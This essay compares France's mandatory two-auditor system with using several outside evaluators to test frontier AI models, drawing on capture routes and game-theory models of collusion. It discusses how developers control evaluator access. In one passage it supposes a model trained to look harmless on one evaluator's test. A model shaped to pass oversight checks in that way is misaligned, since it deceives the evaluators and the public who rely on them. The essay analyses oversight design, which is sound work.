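# Joint audits and multiple independent evaluators as a protection against capture

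## What joint audit, capture and outside evaluation mean

A joint audit is one audit that two or more independent firms carry out together. They share the work, review each other's part and sign one report. In many countries a single auditor is enough, but France requires two for companies that publish consolidated accounts, which cover a whole group of companies. One argument for a second auditor is that two firms are harder for a company to influence than one. The same argument could apply to the testing of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, because developers now let outside organisations test them for dangerous abilities.

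### What a financial auditor does, and who pays

A company's managers write its accounts, and they often have reasons to make the results look good. An auditor is an outside accounting firm that examines the company's records and internal controls and publishes an opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture. *What is an audit?* (2025), an information sheet from Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes the goal as "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty. The auditor tries to reduce the risk of missing a material misstatement to an acceptably low level. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to change the decisions of people who use the accounts, so a large company's miscount of its stationery is not material, but a small fraud may be.

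There is no formula for what counts as "acceptably low". The FRC calls it a matter of professional judgement, and a client can influence that judgement. A company that wants a friendlier opinion needs only a few borderline judgements in its favour, and it can get them without asking anyone to lie.

Audit opinions come in grades. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) list them from best to worst: a clean opinion; a clean opinion with an added explanation; a qualified opinion, which means the accounts are broadly fair but the auditor reports a limit on the audit or a departure from accounting rules; and an adverse opinion or a refusal to give any opinion. Lenders and investors read these opinions, and some loan agreements require an audit, so a bad grade can seriously harm a company.

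Yet the company picks its own auditor. Auditors have a duty to shareholders and the wider public, but they work for organisations that can hire, pay and even fire them, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out. Large companies put a board committee, called the audit committee, between the managers and the auditor. It typically has a key role in choosing the audit firm, agreeing the fee and, if necessary, removing the firm. The *Statutory audit services market study* (2019) by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority judged audit committees "only a partial solution" to the problem that companies select their own auditors.

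### Capture and its four routes

Capture occurs when a checker serves the interests of the party it checks, whether or not it intends to. Money, access, career prospects or familiarity can cause it.

Money is the obvious route to capture. The US energy company Enron collapsed after misreporting its profits. According to figures cited in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An Andersen partner who objected to Enron's accounts risked losing the firm both fees. The consulting also meant that Andersen was auditing work it had helped design.

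Access matters more in AI than in accounting. An evaluator has nothing to do without a model to test, and the developer decides who sees the next one. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may therefore feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that would put future access at risk. (They describe an incentive here, not a proven case of an evaluator giving way.)

The clearest example of capture through careers comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees represent it in certifying Boeing's own aircraft. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, internal surveys emerged showing that 39% of these employees perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. They depended for their salaries on the company they were checking, and a researcher at an AI evaluator who hopes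 to work for the developer next year has a milder form of the same conflict of interest.

Familiarity can capture an auditor without any payment or threat. An auditor sees the client's finance staff every year but may never meet its shareholders, and people worry less about harming a statistical victim than a known one, according to the article in MIT Sloan Management Review. In the experiments reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), affiliation with an interested party swayed people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said.

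That last finding is why the definition of capture leaves out intent. In their 2006 article, Moore and colleagues use the term "moral seduction" for the slow build-up of pressures to slant a conclusion, which most professionals do not notice. They also report the opposing argument that most professionals keep to high ethical standards, and that an auditor with consulting ties to a client understands its accounts better. This defence has some force, since auditors, unlike participants in an experiment, can lose their licences. But high standards are a weak protection against a bias that the person cannot see, and a second checker with different ties to the client might see it.

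### What an outside evaluator of an AI model does

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, sorts this work into three functions in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Evaluators may confirm the developer's own tests, test the model with their own methods (including attempts to get round its safeguards), or supply expertise that the developer lacks. OpenAI describes a similar mix of independent tests in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject specialists.

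In a typical pre-release evaluation, the evaluator receives a near-final version of the model and gives it tasks, such as answering questions about laboratory procedures or breaking into a practice network. It then has to interpret the scores, which is often harder than getting them. A high score on a test about pathogens may mean that the model could help someone build a weapon, or just that it knows a lot of microbiology.

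Outside evaluators have often worked under poor conditions. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI, reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently they often tested only a model's final version, shortly before its public release. Some had days instead of weeks to test, and they often shared one connection to the model with other testers, with a limit on queries, according to Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). In autumn 2026 developers began to admit embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with access to internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names three outside organisations that work with the company, and OpenAI signed agreements with four in November, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*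 (2026).

It is tempting to call all this auditing, and some people do. There are three differences that matter for any comparison with accounts.

Auditors work to standards that other people write and enforce. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the rules, registers audit firms, inspects their work and disciplines them, as its *Investor Bulletin* (2025) explains. Little of this exists for AI evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that comparing different evaluators' results is difficult without technical standards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) stated that there were not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. AEF-1, a first set of contract terms for evaluations, has some early users. It covers matters such as conflicts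 of interest but does not settle how safe a model has to be.

An evaluator also does not usually pass or fail a model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gave a typical verdict in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Its staff agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A reader learns more from such a verdict than from a clean audit opinion on a company's accounts, but it is much harder to write a rule that depends on one.

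Companies listed on US stock exchanges have had to publish audited accounts for more than 90 years, while frontier developers mostly take part in outside evaluation by choice, as Brundage and colleagues described the field in January 2026. Developers also have a great deal of leverage over the timing, scope and publication of these evaluations. They often keep a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from the evaluator's published report. For example, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying that the details could help other developers move faster.

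### Four ways to use two checkers

"Two evaluators" can describe several different arrangements, which protect against different things. Suppose a developer called Corvane is about to release a model and claims that it cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon and that it cannot break into a well-defended company network on its own. Corvane brings in two evaluators, Ash and Birch. Ash's scoring program has a bug that marks some correct answers on the biology test as wrong, so the model looks less capable than it is.

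**Both run the same test.** Birch gives the model the same biology questions as Ash and gets a higher score. The two compare notes and find the bug. This is redundancy, in which more than one checker examines the same claim so that a failure by one does not go unnoticed. The Frontier Model Forum calls this replication testing and reports that it often exposes errors in how someone ran a test, or a model's surprising sensitivity to small changes in wording. It will not help if the questions are bad, because Ash and Birch will then get the same misleading answer. Redundancy is more reliable in food safety, where dairy farmers, processing plants and government inspectors all test milk, with different methods and incentives. If one of them misses contamination, another has a good chance of finding it at a different stage.

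**They divide the work and review each other.** In a joint audit, Ash takes biology and Birch takes the network. Each then reviews the other's evidence and conclusions, which is called cross-review, and both sign a single report. The audit's redundancy comes only from the cross-review, so whether Birch finds the bug depends on how closely it looks. It may well find the bug if it opens the scoring files, but almost certainly won't if it reads only Ash's summary.

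**They take separate topics and don't check each other's work.** The work is divided the same way, but nobody at Birch looks at the biology results, so the bug reaches the published findings. This is complementary evaluation, in which each checker examines a different claim. It widens coverage, which is useful if Birch employs no biologists, but it provides no redundancy. AI evaluators tend to specialise in this way, with SecureBio focusing on biological risks and Apollo Research on deception. An outsider can mistake this for a joint audit, because two respected names are attached to the same model.

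**One reviews the other's finished work.** Ash tests both claims and writes a report, and Birch reads it and states where it agrees. Birch is in a good position to notice a conclusion that goes further than the evidence. It will probably miss the bug, because reading about the methods cannot reveal errors that appear only when somebody runs the test. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report was similar, but METR reviewed the developer's own analysis rather than another evaluator's. In 2019, the Competition and Markets Authority proposed a similar arrangement for British accounting. It wanted joint audits for most large listed companies and suggested that some exempt companies could instead have a peer review, which the regulator would commission and receive while the audit was under way. The regulator would appoint that reviewer, whereas Corvane chose both Ash and Birch.

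Adding a second checker can also make the first one worse. Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each member of a group to do less, or object less, because others could act. Even without pressure from Corvane, Birch may skim the biology section because Ash has the biologists, and someone at Ash may let an odd result go because Birch will be signing too.

Current proposals for AI do not always distinguish between these arrangements. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked developers to embed several evaluators "across a range of priority risk areas" and to let them report where their conclusions differ. Spreading evaluators across risk areas is complementary evaluation. But two evaluators can contradict each other about a claim only if both have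 examined it, and the signatories did not ask for that overlap.

Suppose a rule required Corvane to accept two or more evaluators for the same claims. Corvane might find them harder to influence than one, because it would have to win over all of them, and each would know that another might publish a different answer. But it might not, because Corvane could still choose and pay all the evaluators and decide what they see, and each evaluator could rely on the others and blame them if things went wrong.

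## How France's two-auditor rule works

France has required some companies to have two auditors since 1966. The law of 24 July that year covered companies that raised money from the public, and Parliament passed it in response to serious deficiencies in audits and in how companies were run, according to H3C's *Joint audit in France* (2022). H3C was the French audit regulator until a new authority, H2A, took over at the end of 2023.

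In *Commissaires aux comptes*, a written question to the justice minister, the member of parliament Jean-Jacques Hyest pointed out that the early law did not address the relationship between a company's two auditors, and that it let a partner in an audit firm also take clients in a personal capacity. A company could therefore have two auditors from the same firm, until France banned this in 1993.

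France extended the two-auditor rule in 1984 to companies that publish consolidated accounts. After a further extension in 2003, it also covered banks, finance companies, investment firms and political parties. The current wording for companies comes from *Ordonnance n° 2023-1142 du 06 12 23* (2023), government legislation that reorganised French audit law. It requires anyone who must publish consolidated accounts to appoint at least two auditors. Separate laws cover the financial firms and political parties, and apply only above certain size thresholds.

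A stock-exchange listing no longer triggers the rule by itself. A family-owned group may need two auditors if it has to publish consolidated accounts, and a listed company without subsidiaries may need only one. The 2023 legislation also gave auditors the new job of checking companies' sustainability reports, but made a second checker optional for that work.

Most French audits have one auditor. H2A's *Suivi du marché du contrôle légal des comptes* (2025) counts 210,604 audit appointments in 2024, of which 21,188, or about 10%, were in joint audits. Each joint audit involves at least two appointments, so the share of audited organisations with joint auditors is lower, at 5.3%. That share is about 57% among "public-interest entities", a legal category made up mainly of listed companies, banks and insurers. The 374 listed companies outside banking and insurance had 710 appointments, or nearly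 two each.

Joint audits occur in as many as 55 jurisdictions, according to an International Federation of Accountants estimate cited by H3C, but they are optional in 22 of them. France is the largest economy that requires joint audits for all listed companies with consolidated accounts.

### One audit, from appointment to report

Imagine a listed French group called Valmore, which needs two auditors and appoints the firms Tessier and Roche.

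The French rule requires two auditors but leaves the choice of firms to the company, so Valmore chooses both. A public-interest entity normally has to hold a tender before it appoints a joint auditor, and its audit committee then makes a recommendation. But the company decides which firms to invite, as H2A's *Foire aux questions (FAQ) sur l'application des dispositions encadrant le contrôle légal* (2026) confirms.

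Tessier and Roche must be separate firms with no shared managers, common network, or financial or ownership ties. H2A's sanctions panel also counts indirect ties, such as one investor with a stake in both firms, and does not need evidence that the tie affected anyone's judgement, according to H2A's *Vademecum Commission des sanctions* (2026). Each firm must also tell the other about any additional services it offers to Valmore, so Roche would know if Tessier were hoping for a consulting contract.

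An appointment usually lasts six financial years. A lone auditor of a public-interest entity can stay for 10 years, or 16 if it wins a new tender, whereas two joint auditors who have shared the work from the start can each stay for 24. H2A reasons that having a second auditor already deals with the risk of familiarity. The 24-year limit seems generous, since both firms could grow too comfortable with the same finance department over 20 years. But the two appointments generally end in different years, so one auditor is often newer than the other. H3C argued that long terms protect auditors, because a client cannot simply drop one that raises concerns.

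Before they accept, both firms have to check that they have the skills and staff for the job. They then agree with Valmore on how to split the work and what each firm will be paid, and put this in an engagement letter, which Valmore has to approve. Valmore therefore has some say over the division of work as well as the choice of firms.

The planning follows NEP 100, a professional standard for joint audits. The national auditors' institute (CNCC) gives the current text, dated July 2023, in *NEP-100. Audit des comptes réalisé par plusieurs commissaires aux comptes* (2023). Tessier and Roche each study Valmore's business, assess where its accounts are most likely to be wrong and decide how big an error would have to be to matter. They compare their answers and agree on a plan only after both have done this. If Tessier would tolerate an error of €5 million and Roche only €2 million, they have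 to settle the difference before testing starts. The audit has redundancy at this stage because both firms have answered the same questions separately.

Next they divide the testing. Tessier might take sales and the foreign subsidiaries, while Roche takes stock, loans and pensions. Neither firm repeats the other's tests, so a joint audit does not cost twice as much as an ordinary one.

The firms also have to swap parts of the work from time to time. H3C did not set a timetable, but in its *Foire aux questions sur l'exercice du co-commissariat aux comptes* (2022) it regarded a permanent division of work with cross-review as less than a full joint audit. After a swap, Roche tests the sales figures that Tessier used to test, and may notice something that Tessier had missed for years. This gives the audit some redundancy over time, but too late to help anyone who relied on the earlier accounts.

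The next step is cross-review, in which each firm reviews the other's work. Roche has to judge whether Tessier did the tests the two firms had planned, whether it collected enough suitable evidence and whether its conclusions make sense. If Roche is not convinced, it has to do further work until it can support its own opinion. Talking regularly with Tessier and attending the closing meetings is not enough, even if Roche knows the company well and trusts Tessier. The reviewers need enough experience in the subject and have to finish before the firms deliver their report. Each firm must give the other unlimited access to its working files, and Roche cannot excuse an inadequate review by saying that Tessier refused access.

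But NEP 100 does not require either firm to repeat the other's tests. In the Corvane example, a French-style rule would require Birch to examine the evidence behind Ash's summary, but not to rerun the biology test.

Tessier and Roche also deal jointly with Valmore's managers and board on important matters, including any disagreement between the two auditors. H3C's *Le co-commissariat aux comptes* (2022) lists this among the system's advantages, on the grounds that several auditors are in a stronger position than one when they disagree with a client.

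At the end they write and both sign one report, which normally contains a single opinion. If Tessier thinks the accounts are fair and Roche does not, neither can outvote the other, and the report gives both opinions with reasons. Any investor could then see that one of Valmore's auditors had objected.

When the two audit firms cannot agree on their respective contributions, they take the matter to the president of their regional auditors' institute, or to both presidents if they belong to different institutes. When the auditors and the company disagree about fees, a regional president has three months to negotiate a settlement, after which either side can take the dispute to a panel of the regulator. A company therefore cannot always use the fee to punish an auditor, although it still negotiates the initial fee.

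### How equal the shares have to be

NEP 100 requires a balanced division of work. It does not define "balanced" with a number, and H3C found that some firms were dividing the work very unevenly. H3C therefore issued a formal opinion, *Avis 2012-01* (2012), which set thresholds for each firm's share of the hours and of the fees in audits with two auditors.

| Larger firm's share | How the regulator treats the split |
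|---|---|
| Up to 60% of both hours and fees | Presumes that it is balanced |
| Over 60% of either, but no more than 70% | Makes no presumption, so the firms have more to explain |
| Over 70% of either, but under 90% | Presumes that it is unbalanced and expects the firms to correct it soon |
| 90% or more of either | Always treats it as unbalanced |

Suppose Valmore's audit takes 3,000 hours. Tessier and Roche each spend 300 hours on tasks they cannot divide, such as the initial risk assessment, the cross-review and the final check that the accounts make sense as a whole. Of the remaining 2,400 hours, Tessier does 1,500 and Roche 900. That brings Tessier's total to 1,800 hours, exactly 60% of the audit, so the hours look fine.

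But Tessier charges €150 an hour and Roche only €90, so Tessier earns €270,000 and Roche €108,000. Tessier therefore receives about 71% of the fees. The regulator would presume that the split was unbalanced, because one measure over the limit is enough. The firms could fix this by moving 400 hours of testing to Roche. Tessier would then have 1,400 hours (47%) and €210,000 of the €354,000 in fees (59%), and the regulator would presume that the split was balanced.

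These thresholds are only a starting point, except for the one at 90%. An equal split of hours can be unbalanced if one team is much less experienced. An unequal split can be acceptable if, for example, Valmore organises its accounts by region and one region is much larger, or if one firm already audits the main subsidiaries. A firm may also keep some work for itself if it has special expertise outside accounting, such as the actuarial skills needed to value pension promises.

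H3C rejected several other reasons for splitting the work unequally. Some companies had a "single auditor" policy, which meant they wanted one main contact and kept the second firm's share as small as possible. Others argued that one firm had too few staff or lacked knowledge the job required. Under H3C's approach, a firm that does not understand banking cannot jointly audit a bank by leaving the banking work to the other firm. AI evaluators tend to specialise, so they might find this condition hard to meet.

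The two auditors must also balance their work separately on the group's consolidated accounts and on the parent company's own accounts. Tessier cannot do nearly all the work on the consolidated accounts and let Roche make up its hours elsewhere.

### Who is liable when both auditors sign

Suppose that Tessier and Roche approve Valmore's accounts, the accounts turn out to be badly wrong, and a bank that relied on them loses €10 million. In principle each firm answers only for its own faults. But the law treats two auditors who sign one opinion as holding the same view, so a court may find that they committed the same fault. If each firm's fault contributed to the loss, the bank can claim the full €10 million from whichever firm it prefers. A firm that pays everything can then recover the other's share. (H3C's English overview describes the two as liable "severally", but the French text has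 *solidairement*, which English lawyers would call joint and several liability.)

This gives Roche a strong reason to check Tessier's work carefully. It also gives Roche a reason to put any disagreement in the report, because an auditor who has openly dissented is not presumed to share the other's view. But the firms' professional insurance covers the risk, which weakens the incentive.

In disciplinary cases, by contrast, the regulator judges each auditor's conduct separately. A penalty against Tessier does not automatically extend to Roche, though both may still be penalized for the same failure. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled in 2023 that a joint auditor who signs the report cannot ignore the checks behind it. Roche therefore could not defend itself by saying that checking sales was Tessier's job.

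### What inspectors have found

The two-auditor system depends on whether auditors follow the rules when nobody is checking. In 2024, inspectors examined 53 firms that audit public-interest entities and 700 that do not, according to H2A's *Synthèse du programme de contrôle 2024*. H2A's *Rapport annuel 2025 de la Haute autorité de l'audit* gives the 2025 figures as 47 and 720. H2A delegated 686 of the 2025 inspections to the CNCC, the profession's own institute, but none of these involved firms with public-interest clients. Inspectors visit every firm at least once every six years, and those that audit large public-interest entities at least once every three.

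In *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, the regulator H3C said that for 15 years its inspectors had made it a priority to check whether joint auditors agreed on their approach, balanced their work and properly documented their cross-reviews. It concluded that the "vast majority" of joint audits were now balanced and effective, but gave no figure. Elsewhere H3C acknowledged that inspectors had found problems with cross-review, and added that they choose audits by risk and so often inspect joint ones. The annual totals above count inspections of firms, not joint audits, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate for joint audits.

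The rulings of the sanctions panel and the Conseil d'État give a better idea of what goes wrong. If an auditor's file contains no record of a cross-review on the day the report is signed, the panel treats the review as never done. In a 2025 ruling, the panel also found that questionnaires and worksheets did not prove that an auditor had critically examined a colleague's work, because they did not show the type or extent of the colleague's tests. The same rules bind auditors when a company chooses a joint audit voluntarily.

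France intends to keep this system while it rewrites much of the rest of its audit rules. Under H2A's *Programme de travail 2026 de la commission de normalisation*, the regulator is basing French audit standards on the international ones that other European countries already use. It planned to start with 20 standards in 2026 and expects the work to take several years. NEP 100 will remain a national standard, with changes to its terms where the new texts require them.

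### Why Denmark dropped its rule

Denmark required joint audits for listed companies from 1930 to 2005, according to H3C. A comparative study by Jemaa, Jeppesen and Mhirsi, which H3C summarises, also places the start of joint audits there in the 1930s but dates the requirement for listed companies to 1973. The Danish rule made both auditors liable, much as in France. But it let the client company decide how they shared the work and the fees, and no regulator seems to have monitored the fee split.

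Joint liability was not enough to make Danish auditors share the work evenly, even though the junior firm was risking its own money on the senior firm's judgement. In a survey published by Thinggaard and Kiertzner in 2008, which H3C quotes second-hand, one firm received more than 80% of the fees in over half of the audits. France's regulator would presume all of those audits unbalanced. The dominant firm also tended to get more of the client's other work.

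A Danish guidance note of 1995 recommended that both auditors take part in planning, testing, cross-review and reporting, but it set no minimum share for either. Danes began to talk of the "lunch auditor", who attended a few meetings, read the plan and the summary, and signed. Such extreme cases were apparently not widespread, but the term became associated with joint audits in general.

After a major scandal at a listed company, the Danish parliament passed a law in 2001 to end the two-auditor requirement. Critics had called it a burden on companies, and they must have been hard to argue with when many second auditors did so little. Once companies had a choice, most quickly dropped the second auditor. The share of listed companies with a single auditor was 68% in 2005, 82% in 2007 and 98% in 2019.

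Large audit firms grew in France in the 1980s and 1990s, as they did in Denmark, but the French authorities kept intervening to make the second auditor matter. They extended the rule in 1984, banned companies from using two auditors from the same firm in 1993, adopted NEP 100 in 2007 and published the thresholds in 2012. Jemaa and colleagues attribute the survival of the French system largely to measures like these. The explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two countries cannot rule out other causes, and H3C had an obvious interest in being credited. Even so, Denmark clearly shows that a company can formally have two auditors but, for most practical purposes, only one.

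## The case that several evaluators are harder to capture

The case for several evaluators assumes that each of them does real work. A company that wants a more favorable answer then has to persuade more people, any of whom might report the attempt. Denmark's "lunch auditors" gave no such protection because they barely took part in the audit.

Some of those who make this case have something to gain from it. H3C was defending a rule that it enforced. Forvis Mazars' *The Benefits of Joint Audit* calls joint audits the only proven way for new firms to start auditing large multinationals. Forvis Mazars itself benefits from them, because it ranks just behind the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) in France, and a company that needs a second auditor may well hire it. Oliver Marnet, a researcher at the University of Southampton, is more independent. He and his co-authors declare no funding or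 conflicts of interest for their paper on joint audits, although Forvis Mazars promotes a later review of his.

The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and many academics signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter in September 2026. Staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce also signed in a personal capacity, though their organisations might get more work if developers embedded several evaluators.

### What it takes to capture two checkers

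Corvane needs only Ash's silence to hide a fault in its model if Ash is the sole evaluator, but it also needs Birch's if Birch tests the same claim. Forvis Mazars' *The case for joint audit* (2021) quotes academic work that says two audit firms are less likely to give in to a client at the same time than one firm is on its own. Two firms also share the fees, so each has less to lose by objecting. If two firms had split the $52 million that Enron paid Arthur Andersen, each would have risked less income by objecting. This depends on the size of the firm, though, because half of a large fee may be most of a small firm's income.

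Having two evaluators also means that one remains if the company drops the other. Suppose Ash finds that Corvane's model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and Corvane ends Ash's contract. If Ash was the only evaluator, perhaps nobody else outside the company knows what it found. If Birch was also evaluating the model, it would still have access, and it would know about the finding if the two had been sharing results. Forvis Mazars describes a similar benefit as continuity, since the remaining auditor still understands the client's business when the other leaves. The remaining auditor would also know what the other was worried about.

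But Birch might instead learn from Ash's departure to keep quiet. To prevent this, the open letter's signatories ask for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that evaluators can count on even when their conclusions embarrass the developer.

A checker tempted to stay silent also has to worry about what the other will say. The usual French example is the media group Vivendi Universal, which in the early 2000s had Arthur Andersen as one of its two auditors. According to research quoted by Forvis Mazars, Andersen said nothing about an irregularity in Vivendi's accounting for a deal involving the broadcaster BSkyB. The other auditor, the smaller firm Salustro Reydel, disclosed it with the support of the financial market authorities. H3C credits the presence of two auditors with exposing problems at Vivendi and at the perfume retailer Marionnaud. The Vivendi case is little evidence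 of how often one auditor speaks up when the other will not, and Salustro Reydel had the authorities' support.

Forvis Mazars argues that two firms that agree with each other can resist management together. A finance director can tell one auditor that it has misunderstood the business, but this is less convincing when two firms have separately reached the same view. The open letter would give AI evaluators a similar opportunity, because it asks developers to let them speak to the board promptly and without a filter. A board might dismiss one warning as the product of an overcautious team, but would find it harder to dismiss two.

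Finally, evaluators with different methods can find different faults. Ash might ask the model written questions about biology, while Birch watches volunteers attempt laboratory tasks with the model's help. If Corvane trained the model to look harmless on Ash's questions, the model would still have to look harmless in Birch's test.

This is closest to the letter's own reason for embedding several organisations. The letter asks for "differing viewpoints and areas of expertise" and does not present the number of evaluators as a defence against capture. But letting evaluators report where they disagree, with each other or with the company's own staff, would make capture harder to hide. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) warns that frontier companies largely control what evaluators test, who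 pays them and what becomes public. Under those conditions, a published disagreement may be the only sign of trouble that outsiders see.

### Turning two auditors against each other

Economists have worked out when the fear of exposure should be enough to keep two auditors honest. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, assume that any auditor will take a bribe if it pays.

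Suppose a company, Valmore, gains €100,000 if its auditors hide something from shareholders. If Tessier is the only auditor, Valmore will pay Tessier up to €100,000 to hide it. The shareholders could offer Tessier a reward for telling the truth, but they would have to match the bribe, which would use up everything they recovered.

Now suppose the shareholders hire both Tessier and Roche, who report at the same time. If the reports conflict, the honest firm gets a €60,000 reward and the other suffers a penalty worth €60,000. Valmore will not spend more than the €100,000 it stands to gain, so it offers each firm €50,000 to lie. The table shows each firm's gain or loss, in thousands of euros, on top of its normal fee.

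| | Roche tells the truth | Roche lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Tessier tells the truth** | Tessier 0, Roche 0 | Tessier +60, Roche −10 |
| **Tessier lies** | Tessier −10, Roche +60 | Tessier +50, Roche +50 |

If Roche tells the truth, Tessier loses €10,000 by lying and nothing by being honest. If Roche lies, Tessier gets €60,000 for exposing the lie and only €50,000 for joining in. Tessier therefore does better by telling the truth whatever Roche does, and the same is true of Roche. Both report honestly, although each would have been €50,000 richer if both had lied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here the shareholders benefit, and they don't have to pay the reward because there is no lie to expose.

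The scheme works if *P* ≥ *B* and *R* > *B*, where *P* is the penalty, *R* the reward and *B* the bribe to each auditor. Both bribes have to come out of the same gain, so a reward of slightly more than half that gain is enough. Valmore can't get round this by paying one firm more than the other, because to make lying worthwhile for both it would have to offer each at least €60,000, or €120,000 in total.

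A bribe to an AI evaluator could be access to the next AI model or a renewed contract instead of cash. It is harder to say whether real evaluators meet the assumptions of Kofman and Lawarrée's model, in which both auditors discover the truth without effort or error, see the same information and hold evidence that proves it. The auditors also can't talk to each other, and they play the game only once. Kofman and Lawarrée acknowledge that collusion becomes more likely if the same players meet repeatedly.

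French joint auditors must talk to each other, and they can work together for up to 24 years. They receive no bounty for exposing a partner, although an auditor who dissents in the report is not presumed to have shared the partner's view. AI evaluators often have little more than their reputations to gain or lose. The model therefore supports the idea that two checkers could police each other, but it poorly describes how they work now.

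The timing of the reports also matters. Because two auditors cost more than one, Kofman and Lawarrée asked whether the owner could send the second only some of the time, after the first had reported nothing wrong. If neither firm knows whether it is the first to visit, Tessier may suspect that Roche takes bribes, but it can earn the reward only if Roche has already visited and lied. Even if a second visit is certain, Tessier has only a 50% chance of being second, so honesty is worth €30,000 on average, less than the €50,000 Valmore can afford to offer. A bigger penalty does not necessarily prevent the bribery, because nobody catches either firm if both lie.

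The solution is to sometimes tell the later auditor that it arrived second. An auditor who knows this is sure of the reward, so it will demand a bigger bribe than Valmore can afford. The earlier auditor then risks the penalty, and will refuse a bribe if the penalty is large enough. Valmore must not know whether the later auditor has been told.

### Giving each regulator part of the picture

Kofman and Lawarrée study redundant evaluation, in which both auditors look at the same thing. Laffont and Martimort (1994), in *Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior*, study something closer to complementary evaluation, with regulation split between several self-interested regulators who each learn something different about the company.

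A hypothetical water company wants to hide how cheaply it can pump water and repair its pipes, so that it can justify higher prices. Hiding the pumping costs is worth €10 million to the company if the repair costs stay hidden too, but only €4 million if the repair costs become known. A single regulator who knows both costs can ask for nearly €10 million to keep quiet about pumping. To prevent this, the government would have to offer the regulator a reward of about €10 million for the truth.

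If one regulator checks pumping and another checks repairs, the pumping regulator does not know what the other has found or will report. To be sure the company will accept its offer, it must ask for less than €4 million, so the government can outbid the company with a much smaller reward. A repairs regulator who tells the truth also unintentionally makes a corrupt deal over pumping less valuable.

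This conclusion depends on regulators making "safe" demands, which the company would accept whatever its circumstances. A regulator willing to gamble might ask for €10 million and sometimes get it. The government also has to adjust its rewards to take advantage of the split.

The biggest assumption is that the regulators do not collude. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, calls this the major weakness of such arguments, because two regulators who colluded perfectly would be no better than one. He thinks collusion will usually be imperfect, since each regulator knows things the other does not, but accepts that the risk makes separating regulators less valuable.

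Laffont also warns that checkers who supervise each other can easily trade favours. Tessier might go easy on Roche's files if Roche goes easy on Tessier's. This complicates the case for French joint audits, which depend on cross-review. Reading each other's files helps the two firms catch mistakes, but it also breaks down the separation that makes collusion difficult in Laffont and Martimort's model.

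Evaluators can also be separated in time. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, compare a single monitor who inspects a dangerous business both before and after an accident with two monitors who each do one of these jobs. Any monitor might take a bribe. A company that deals with only one can spread its bribes over both occasions, which makes them easier to pay. With two monitors, the first risks the second uncovering both the company's negligence and the bribe. The model therefore favours separation. One of the paper's examples is Canada, where the transport department both set aviation safety standards and investigated crashes until the government gave the investigations to an independent board.

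If Ash tests only biology and Birch only cyberattacks, neither can contradict the other's findings, so Kofman and Lawarrée's mechanism does not apply. Laffont and Martimort's might still apply if hiding one danger is worth less to Corvane once the other becomes known. Hiriart and colleagues' model suggests that an evaluator who approves a model before release should not also investigate the incidents that follow. Under the open letter's proposal, embedded evaluators would examine both models and serious incidents, and the same organisation could do both jobs.

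### Making auditors more sceptical

In all these models, a checker knows the truth and decides whether to misreport it for gain. But an auditor who sincerely believes the client's account isn't lying, so a penalty for lying may have no effect. *Joint audit*, by Marnet, Barone and Gwilliam, argues that a second team can help with this kind of capture too.

Professional scepticism is the habit of questioning what managers say instead of looking for reasons to accept it. Research suggests that auditors often lack it. They tend to seek evidence that confirms what they already think, and they become more attached to a judgement once they are responsible for it. They also search less hard for contrary evidence when they know what the client and their own colleagues believe. A close-knit team may then accept weak evidence because nobody wants to object.

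Auditors from another firm have less reason to defend a judgement the first firm made. Say that Tessier accepted three years ago that Valmore's struggling Spanish subsidiary would recover. Changing its mind now would embarrass Tessier, because readers might ask whether the earlier accounts were wrong. If Roche joined the audit only this year, it can look at the subsidiary afresh. A firm that had also signed Valmore's accounts for 10 years would have much less of this advantage.

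A second team also changes whom the auditors have to satisfy. According to research cited by Marnet and colleagues, auditors who feel answerable to managers tend to adopt the managers' preferred accounting methods, while those who expect a review of their work consider more explanations for what they find. If Tessier knows that Roche will ask why it believed in the Spanish recovery, it will need a better reason than the finance director's apparent confidence.

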